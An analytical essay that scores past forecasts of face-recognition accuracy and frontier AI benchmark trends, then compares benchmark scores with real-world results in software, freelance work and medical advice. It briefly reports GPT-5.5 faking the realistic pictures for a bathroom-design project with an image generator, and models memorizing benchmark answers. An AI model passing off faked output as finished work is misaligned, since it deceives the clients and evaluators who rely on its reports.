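The open question was more useful, because NIST's announcement, carried in Identity Week's *NIST evaluates face recognition identification algorithms*, pointed to a round of tests already under way that might answer it. In that round, the best miss rate at a strict threshold nearly halved within four months, so the revolution was not over. Later, the answer depended on the type of photo. In 1:1 comparisons of border photos after 2022, errors fell about as slowly as in 2010–2013, the period that Grother and colleagues had called "evolution", but they kept falling fast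 on faces turned far to the side.

### The threefold fall that NIST expected

FedScoop's *Biometrics are pushed to improve as DHS, NIST continue to test algorithms* reported in July 2019 that NIST expected to announce "about a factor of 3 reduction" in errors on mugshots in the coming months, on top of the 20-fold fall between 2013 and 2018. The article does not specify which error measure the prediction refers to, so we have to check it against several. The reductions below are calculated from results NIST published that September for a gallery of 12 million people.

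| What counts as a miss | Reduction, June to October 2018 |
|---|---|
| Best of any developer: outside the top 50, all photos enrolled | None |
| Best of any developer: not ranked first | 1.5-fold |
| The same, without unusable photos and wrong labels | 2.1-fold |
| Best of any developer: below threshold, FPIR 0.001 | 1.8-fold |
| NEC: below threshold, FPIR 0.001 | 3.4-fold |
| NEC: not ranked first | 10-fold |

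The expected threefold fall was too large on every measure of the best score here. It was about right for NEC at a strict threshold, and far too small for NEC's top-rank searches. NIST named ten developers, including NEC, that had cut their misses at least in half, so staff may have been thinking of a typical improving company.

It also involved little forecasting about technology, because developers had submitted these algorithms in October 2018 and NIST staff had probably seen many of the results by the following July. Even people that close to the data could give a number that was right or wrong depending on which row a reader checked.

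NIST gave clear dates when it predicted its own publications, and most were too optimistic. In November 2018 it expected to publish the results for the October algorithms in the first quarter of 2019, but the report is dated 11 September. The study of demographic effects slipped further. In April 2018 Grother expected it in 2018, and by November the agency expected it in early 2019. The study, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), is dated 19 December 2019. Only the last forecast was right, and it was made in September 2019, when NIST said the study would appear "in 2019" and less than four months of the year were left.

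### Fifty-fold in five years

The boldest measurable claim about accuracy came from a developer. Klare (2022), in *The Pros and Cons of Face Recognition*, told a NIST conference that the industry's false non-match rate had fallen about 50-fold in five years, at a false match rate of one in a million. Klare expected more improvements but listed limits, including twins, spoofs and make-up. In March 2023 Klare's company, ROC (Rank One Computing), published an article based on the talk, which concluded that the exponential improvements "will not likely slow anytime soon".

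A 50-fold fall in 60 months is a halving time of about ten and a half months. Continuing at that pace for three years gives

50^(3/5) ≈ 10.5

so errors should have fallen about tenfold. The table sets this against the gains that Klare measured in April 2025, and its last column shows how long each would have taken at the earlier pace.

| Photos compared | Measured fall in about three years | Time needed at the earlier pace |
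|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | Almost none | Almost none |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1.3-fold | 4 months |
| Visa photo and border photo | 1.5-fold | 6 months |
| Faces turned more than 45 degrees | Over 3-fold | At least 17 months |

None of the four results came close to a tenfold fall. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the three years it covers began several months before the talk. But at the old pace, there would still have been a 6.6-fold fall in the 29 months from the talk to April 2025. The mugshot result may mostly reflect a saturated test, but saturation is a less convincing explanation for the border and kiosk results.

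The same article also warned that face recognition would struggle to cross some hard boundaries and that the effect resembling Moore's law "may taper out" eventually. The warning was right, and the slowdown came sooner than "eventually" suggests, since Klare later dated the end of the exponential fall to 2022, the year of the talk. But the predictions that progress wouldn't slow soon and that it would slow at some point could hardly both be wrong. Only the first gives any idea of timing, so it is the one to score, and it was wrong unless "soon" meant a few months at most.

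Klare had good reasons for optimism, since the 50-fold figure was real and training photos were plentiful. But part of that gain probably came from companies catching up, as Rank One itself had done, and a company can do that only once. A year before the talk, *Edge Cases in Automated Face Recognition* (Klare, 2021) had asked whether the problem was "becoming solved" and called for tests at much lower false match rates, so Klare knew that the standard measure might soon be unable to show further progress. Klare also presented the figures that contradicted the forecast.

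### Would bias stay or disappear?

*The Perpetual Line-up*, a 2016 Georgetown Law report, predicted that errors in police searches would fall most heavily on African Americans. NIST's 2019 study supports much of this for false positives, though American Indians had the highest false positive rate. The prediction was wrong for misses, at least on mugshots, where black people had the lowest miss rate.

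A few search algorithms in the 2019 study showed no bias, which contradicts the stronger claim that bias is inherent in the technology. MIT Technology Review also noted that algorithms developed in Asian countries had very little difference in false positives between Asian and white faces. It is more accurate to say that the typical product is biased. In 2021 Klare denied that top-tier algorithms were "deeply biased", but gave no threshold for "deeply".

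In December 2018, Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements*, based on an interview with Grother, reported an expectation that differences between groups would shrink as overall accuracy improved. The forecast was right about absolute differences in missed matches, but those differences did not clearly shrink as a ratio, and large gaps in false matches remain in some products. A reader could easily have taken the forecast to cover both kinds of error.

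### Missing people and overdue upgrades

In October 2018 the research company Gartner (2018) predicted that by 2023 AI face recognition would reduce the number of missing people in "mature markets" by 80% compared with 2018. This prediction is unusually well suited to scoring because it has a number, a deadline and a baseline.

American police entered 612,846 missing person cases in the national database in 2018, according to Fox 13's *More than 600,000 of Americans go missing every year; most are ‘runaways’* (2019). The 80% reduction Gartner predicted would have left about 123,000. Figures from the Black and Missing Foundation add up to 563,389 for 2023, a fall of 8%. Even if face recognition caused all of that fall, which is very unlikely, Gartner's predicted reduction was ten times too large.

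The number of new cases is an imperfect measure, because it includes people whom police find within an hour. But this also points to a flaw in the prediction. Face recognition can help identify people after they go missing, as it did for almost 3,000 children in New Delhi, but it does little to stop a teenager from running away. Gartner expected the benefit to come from better photo collections of vulnerable people and from public acceptance. Error rates did keep falling, but a lower error rate does not ensure either.

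When NIST announced its results in November 2018, it made a milder prediction about adoption, saying they were likely to drive a round of upgrades. Nobody seems to have counted upgrades across the industry, so the prediction can't be scored properly. British police, at least, did not update the algorithm on their national database until 2021.

### Which quantities people predicted well

| Claim | Date | Outcome | Type of error |
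|---|---|---|---|
| The system is "disguise-proof" | 2001 | False then, partly true for sunglasses by 2023 | About two decades early |
| The technology is a failure or "a dud" | 2002–2003 | True of the systems tested, but accuracy later rose greatly | None as a description, wrong if read as permanent |
| Errors will grow with the database | 2002 | False alarms grew roughly in proportion, misses very slowly | Did not separate two kinds of error |
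| Engineers will never eliminate false positives | 2004 | True so far | None yet |
| Errors in police searches will fall most heavily on African Americans | 2016 | Largely supported for false positives, not for misses on mugshots | Did not separate two kinds of error |
| Progress matches or beats Moore's law | April 2018 | True until about 2022 | No end date |
| Missing people will fall 80% by 2023 | October 2018 | US cases fell 8% | Treated capability as effect |
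| "Further gains can be expected" | November 2018 | True | None, but very safe |
| Demographic differences will shrink | December 2018 | True for absolute gaps in misses, unclear for ratios | Measure not stated |
| Mugshot errors will fall threefold | July 2019 | 1.5-fold to 2.1-fold for the best top-rank and strict-threshold scores | Measure not stated, probably too high |
| Exponential gains won't slow soon | March 2023 | At most about threefold where the old pace implied tenfold | Extended a recent pace |

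People were good at predicting the direction of average accuracy, which was easy, and at naming lasting limits such as lookalikes. They were much worse at predicting amounts. The largest error was in predicting an effect on society that required many changes besides accuracy.

For part of this period, simple extrapolation would have competed well with the experts. Extending the 2013–2018 pace of improvement came close to the 2021 result at strict thresholds. The same kind of extrapolation had failed badly for 2018, so its success depended on the industry keeping the same methods. Experts should have had an advantage in seeing when those methods were about to change or stop producing gains. Klare came closest by listing the limits, but did not predict when they would be reached.

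One claim is still unresolved. In April 2025 Klare said that errors on highly unconstrained photos were "almost certainly" still falling exponentially. This is hard to test without a rate, because errors that halve every ten years are also falling exponentially. In NIST's 2024 video test, the best system missed 20% of people in television journalism footage. If those errors halve every 24 months, a repeat on the same footage in 2028 should give a miss rate of about 5%. At the average pace of improvement between 2015 and 2024, the miss rate would be about 12%.

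## How well frontier model benchmark curves have been forecast

Anyone who predicted a NIST search score in 2013 had to wait more than four years to check the prediction. Forecasts of frontier model scores can be checked quickly, because companies release models every few months and testers score them within weeks. These forecasts are also more likely to include a number and a date than the predictions about face recognition were.

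### Fitting an S-curve to one benchmark

The score on a single benchmark usually rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off near its maximum. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits this shape with a logistic curve:

y = σ(ax + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here y is a model's score and x is the variable used to predict it, such as release date. The fitted parameters are a, which sets how steeply the score rises, and b, which sets when it rises. The fit includes a model only if no model with a lower x scored higher, so the curve follows the best scores.

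This version assumes that scores will eventually reach 100%. If some questions have wrong answers, or no model can solve them, the curve levels off at a lower ceiling L:

y = L × σ(ax + b)

Early scores provide very little information about L. For example, FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 48 research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. That October, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 12.5%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The first two rows of the table extend two curves through both scores.

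| | July 2025 | October 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with a ceiling of 100% | 5% | 12.5% | 43% | 85% |
| Curve with a ceiling of 50% | 5% | 12.5% | 34% | 47% |
| Best actual score | 5% | 12.5% | 38% | 97.6% |

Eight months after the launch, the two curves were only nine points apart. The best score, GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, fell almost exactly between them. There was no reason yet to reject the lower ceiling, but six months later the best score was nearly twice as high as that ceiling.

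The timing is just as hard to estimate from early data. The upper curve would have passed 90% in August 2026 if GPT-5 Pro had solved seven problems in October, and about six months later if it had solved five. Luck could easily have produced either score, because GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six.

Forecasters can also use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model. If C is the training compute, the curve becomes

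y = σ(a × log C + b)

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fitted an S-curve of this kind to frontier models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. A more flexible curve gave much the same result, so the S-shape seems reasonable for that test. But forecasting scores for a particular date also requires predicting how much compute companies will use, a figure they often keep secret. The curve will also be too low if developers get better answers from the same amount of training.

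### Combining many benchmarks into one index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes how to join easy and hard benchmarks into a single scale that can track progress after the easy ones saturate. Suppose some models took only an old test, others took only a new one, and a few took both. Comparing the two scores of each model that took both shows how much harder the new test is, so all the models can be placed on one scale.

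The statistics come from item-response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In a typical version, which Epoch AI uses for an index of mathematics tests, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is

P = σ(aⱼ × (θᵢ − bⱼ))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With a = 1, that chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 95% when it is three units above.

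Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the same theory to coding, mathematics, knowledge and other tests. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the index's scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model at 160 is therefore better than one at 150, but the percentage difference between their scores has no meaning outside the index. In the original work, estimated ability rose in a roughly straight line over time, even though the method doesn't use dates.

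One number can hide large differences between skills. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 164. Astra scores 170 in mathematics, a record, but its 164 in software engineering is below Fable's 167. A forecast of the overall index could be exactly right and still name the wrong model for a programming job. Nor does a high index guarantee good work, since the two later models that topped it fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

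### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI, expresses ability in human working time. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times, and fits a curve to the results. In its usual form, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) set it out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the chance p of success on a task that takes a person t minutes follows

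ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which p is one half, so it equals 2^(α/β). For example, a model with α = 4.8 and β = 0.7 has a 50% horizon of 116 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 29 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model runs, and models usually finish much faster than people. Among tasks as long as the horizon, a model's chance of success varies from task to task rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

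Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They noted that the pace might have quickened since 2024. They calculated that if the trend held and carried over to real software work, AI would within five years automate many tasks that take a person a month.

METR fits an exponential to the time horizons rather than an S-curve, because growth hasn't slowed and the early part of an S-curve looks exponential. If METR fitted an S-curve, small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings, as they do with FrontierMath.

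According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), models reach an 80% success rate on a task about two doublings of the horizon after earlier models reached 50%. That delay was 14 months at the original pace, but it is only about seven if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as recent estimates suggest.

### Forecasts that were too slow, and some that were too fast

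In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best scores of June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%. The jump on MATH came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. The forecasters had extended a trend that a new method then broke, as happened with face search after 2013.

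In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on other questions. Four questions concerned AI benchmarks, including scores on MATH and MMLU and whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and the AI experts 24.6%. Knowing the field helped, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred.

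Several forecasts from 2025 instead overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. The best score by then was about 75%, up from 64% when the scenario appeared in April, according to a comment in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The score had risen about half as far as predicted. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* was closer, predicting 87% for the best systems by the start of 2026, when the leader, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored about 81%.

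According to another comment in that thread, *AI 2027* also forecast an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August, so the forecast required a nearly tenfold rise in under five months. Opus 4.5, which led METR's results in mid-January, had a 50% horizon only one and a half times GPT-5's. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), ryan_greenblatt recalled finding the case for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was two hours and 17 minutes.

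Six months later, a more cautious forecaster underestimated the same measure. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year, so Cotra had already allowed for some acceleration. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead.

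On the latest figures, one guess looks too low and the other too high. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If a work week means 40 hours, the model's horizon was already well above Cotra's January median by September. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would not pass 100 hours until early 2027. METR has since changed its tasks, so neither comparison is exact, and the year isn't over.

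A simple extrapolation would have done about as well as any of these people if the forecaster had chosen the right rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. The table extrapolates from that figure at two rates.

| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 3 hours | 7 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 8 hours | 27 hours |
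| Estimated from tests | 12 hours | About a work week |

The long-run rate, which had the most data behind it, did much worse than the faster recent rate. In the strict face search tests after 2018, the long-run rate did better, so a forecaster can't rely on a rule such as "always trust the most recent data". Both times, the result depended on whether the recent pace came from a lasting change in method or from a one-off gain.

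### Has the trend sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earliest scores, checked each against scores from the following months, then added one more result and repeated the process. For the Capabilities Index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests, a single straight line through the scores since 2023 predicted badly. The horizons were on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling is a straight line. Two separate lines did best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

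WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers have not trained models for such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a change in trend.

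Part of the apparent speed-up in METR's figures came from a change of tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and retested 14 models (METR, 2026).

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
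| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The older model's horizon fell and the newer models' rose, which steepened the line between them even though the models had not changed. The acceleration appeared with both sets of tasks, but its size depended on which tasks METR included.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a subtler problem with the scale. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that took two minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

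Models crossed that easy stretch in roughly 2023 and 2024, which could have made progress look faster than it was. But the rise from one hour in February 2025 to about 40 hours in September 2026 is entirely above that stretch, and it still works out to a doubling every 3.6 months. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

The level of each horizon is much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over 12, and for Opus 4.6 from 5.3 hours to 66. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had times from human attempts, and METR estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons and their trend, treating the human times as uncertain. A consistent error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than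 10%, because multiplying all the horizons by the same amount doesn't change how fast they grow. If METR had hired faster workers for the harder tasks, however, those tasks would look too short and true growth would be faster than measured growth. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

It is less certain whether progress sped up again after 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR examined Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

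Public scores do not show a second break of that size. The Capabilities Index rose 1.4 points a month from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 (20 points in 14 months) and 1.2 points a month from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra (16 points in 13 months). The horizon's reported doubling time of 3.6 months is no shorter than METR's January estimates for the period since 2024. Both findings could be true. One company can gain on its rivals while the best score improves at its usual pace, as happened with NEC in face recognition in 2018. Anthropic may also have had better models than it had released.

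Meanwhile, METR was running out of long tasks. In May 2026 it warned that its task collection could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, at least some of the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's replacement, which has much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Forecasters extending the old curve would have had no data on either kind of work.

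### Full tests, wrong answers and leaked questions

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from near zero to nearly 100% in 14 months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% and calls the tier saturated. By comparison, results on the 1:1 mugshot test took roughly five years to level off after continuous testing began.

The problem set changed in June 2026, when Epoch AI released a second version with 43 Tier 4 problems, two of them public, according to systems-analysis.ru. The main score uses only private problems, so 97.6% means 40 out of 41. Removing problems can't explain much of the rise. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the original 48, and dropping five it had missed would have raised its score from 38% to 42%. Corrected answers might have raised it further. With so few problems, the new score can't distinguish a model that would solve 90% of similar problems from one that would solve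 99%.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems in its hardest tier, with their solutions, which raised suspicions that its models had learned them. Epoch AI kept the other 20 to itself as a check. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the shared problems and 55% of the hidden ones, the opposite of what leakage would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the shared problems and 42% of the hidden ones. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant.

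When a test has no hidden portion, researchers have to look for leaked questions indirectly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* compares a benchmark with others over time. If scores on one test jump after it is published, relative to the same models' scores on other tests, developers may have trained on its questions, by accident or on purpose. They may instead have trained on similar questions, which would be a real but narrow improvement.

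Leaks seem to matter most where the answers are already public. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have memorized published attacks, but the newer flaws may also be harder, so the 61-point gap is an upper limit on the effect of memorization.

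Errors in a benchmark's answer key lower the highest score a model can reach, as wrong identity labels do in face recognition tests. In July 2025 the research nonprofit FutureHouse found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the chemistry and biology questions it checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, choosing ones that an earlier model had often failed. At least 59% of those 138 tasks, or about 82, had flawed tests or descriptions.

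If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the 2025 forecasts of 85% and 87%. Some later models scored above 84%, so some of the flawed tasks can be passed. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original bug fixes from memory. The flawed tasks lowered scores while memorization raised them, and the published percentage doesn't separate the two effects.

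A score can also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the system also preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's announcement quotes only the higher figure. A forecast of 80% for that date would have been about 17 points too high or 20 points too low, depending on a setting that few forecasters would have thought to specify.

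## Frontier model scores compared with results in use

An accurate forecast of a model's benchmark score can still mislead an employer about what the model will do for the business. Researchers have compared scores with results in use most directly in software development, where models score well and many people already use them.

### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, the best models could fix 40–52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified without help, but AI slowed experienced developers down in a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June of that year. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, although the developers thought it had saved them about 20% of their time. The sixteen developers did 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years, according to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. For each task,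 a random draw decided whether they could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial covered more than 800 tasks.

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
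| Late 2025, from the first trial | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later results rules out zero effect, but METR thinks they probably understate the benefit. More developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some. Of those who did take part, 30–50% held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

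Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps half of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 17%.

A reanalysis of METR's data suggests this kind of bias was real. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI cut the time spent by 6% across all tasks, but by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

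The benefit also depends on who is programming. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites an earlier randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, who became 26% more productive on average. Most of the gain went to junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing, even though the software's benchmark score was the same for both groups.

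### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified counts a bug fix as correct if it passes automated tests. An open-source project's maintainers also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 fixes by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing.

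The adjustment matters because maintainers also reject work by people. METR also gave them 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore counts a model with a 34% approval rate as reaching 50% of the human standard. On this scale, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores.

Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others worked but were badly written. Claude Opus 4's approval rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its fixes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality, an improvement that a manager counting only usable fixes would have missed.

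It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise the code after comments. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested dates from autumn 2025.

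Reviewing the extra code also takes time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026. Individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. A trial that times only the person writing the code would miss these increases. The data can't prove that AI caused them, because teams may also have changed in other ways.

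### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests models on 240 freelance projects that someone had paid for, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 each. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

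The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to about 16% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a final figure of 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, for the leader, Anthropic's Fable 5. The rate doubled about every three and a half months, close to the recent pace of METR's time horizons. As a failure rate, the measure NIST uses for face searches, the same results fell from 97.5% to 84.2%. Some of the improvement may have come from a better set-up, which gave each model up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its drafts.

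Slow adoption can't explain the remaining failures. The models had the client's brief, the files and more than 30 professional programs, and most of their work still fell short of the professional's. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. It made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake the pictures.

The cost of failed attempts may also deter clients. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If every attempt cost that much, a hundred attempts would cost $15,000 and produce about 16 acceptable results, at roughly $950 each. That is more than the average professional's fee, even before the cost of checking the work. A client who knew which projects the model could handle would pay much less per success.

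An automated judge would have made the models look far better. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it to match human decisions on four earlier systems.

| | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier systems | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

From the earlier systems to Opus 4.8, the success rate rose two and a half times when people judged the work and about sixfold when the automated judge did. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch a fake like GPT-5.5's, and AI agents are still poor at using the programs needed to do this. But the automated judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order. Its scores could therefore help a buyer choose a model, though they couldn't predict how often the work would be good enough.

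Project length was also a poor predictor of success. Success rates did not fall as projects got longer, unlike in METR's software tests. Models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they finished in minutes some art and coding work that would take a person hours. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't be used to forecast success in freelance work generally.

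The index also excludes some work that real freelancers do, including customer service, project management and anything that requires live contact with people, according to United Nations University. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the index's projects are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that AI could do a whole job. Employees rely on context, much of which is never written in a brief.

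### Medical advice

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) compared models' medical scores when tested alone with the results people got using them. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult GPT-4o or one of two other models from 2024, and the rest used their usual sources. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who didn't.

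Volunteers often left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion among several wrong ones. In biometrics, this study would count as a scenario test because the volunteers used the whole system. Cheaper tests with exam questions or simulated patients did not predict the volunteers' results.

Doctors didn't gain much from GPT-4 either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors worked through difficult cases. The median score was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

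The models could do these tasks and people were using them, so neither low capability nor slow adoption explains the poor results. Much of the models' ability was lost in their conversations with users. These models are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a higher exam score alone would not show that.

### One success in many attempts

Benchmarks usually report an average success rate, but many users, such as a company using a model to pay staff, need it to succeed every time. If a model gets a task right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will do ten tasks in a row without a mistake only 35% of the time (0.9^10).

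For other users, one success is enough. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and software can check the result. With 200 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

This model would score 2% on a benchmark that allowed one attempt, but a mathematician with enough computing power to keep retrying would almost always get the proof. Real attempts are not fully independent, however. GPT-5, for example, failed some of METR's tasks every time, and more attempts might not have helped.

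The clearest cases of models beating expectations come from mathematics and software security, probably because results in those fields are easy to check reliably. AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, and proof-checking software has confirmed some of the proofs. Benchmarks such as FrontierMath compare answers with a key, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a model could solve an open problem.

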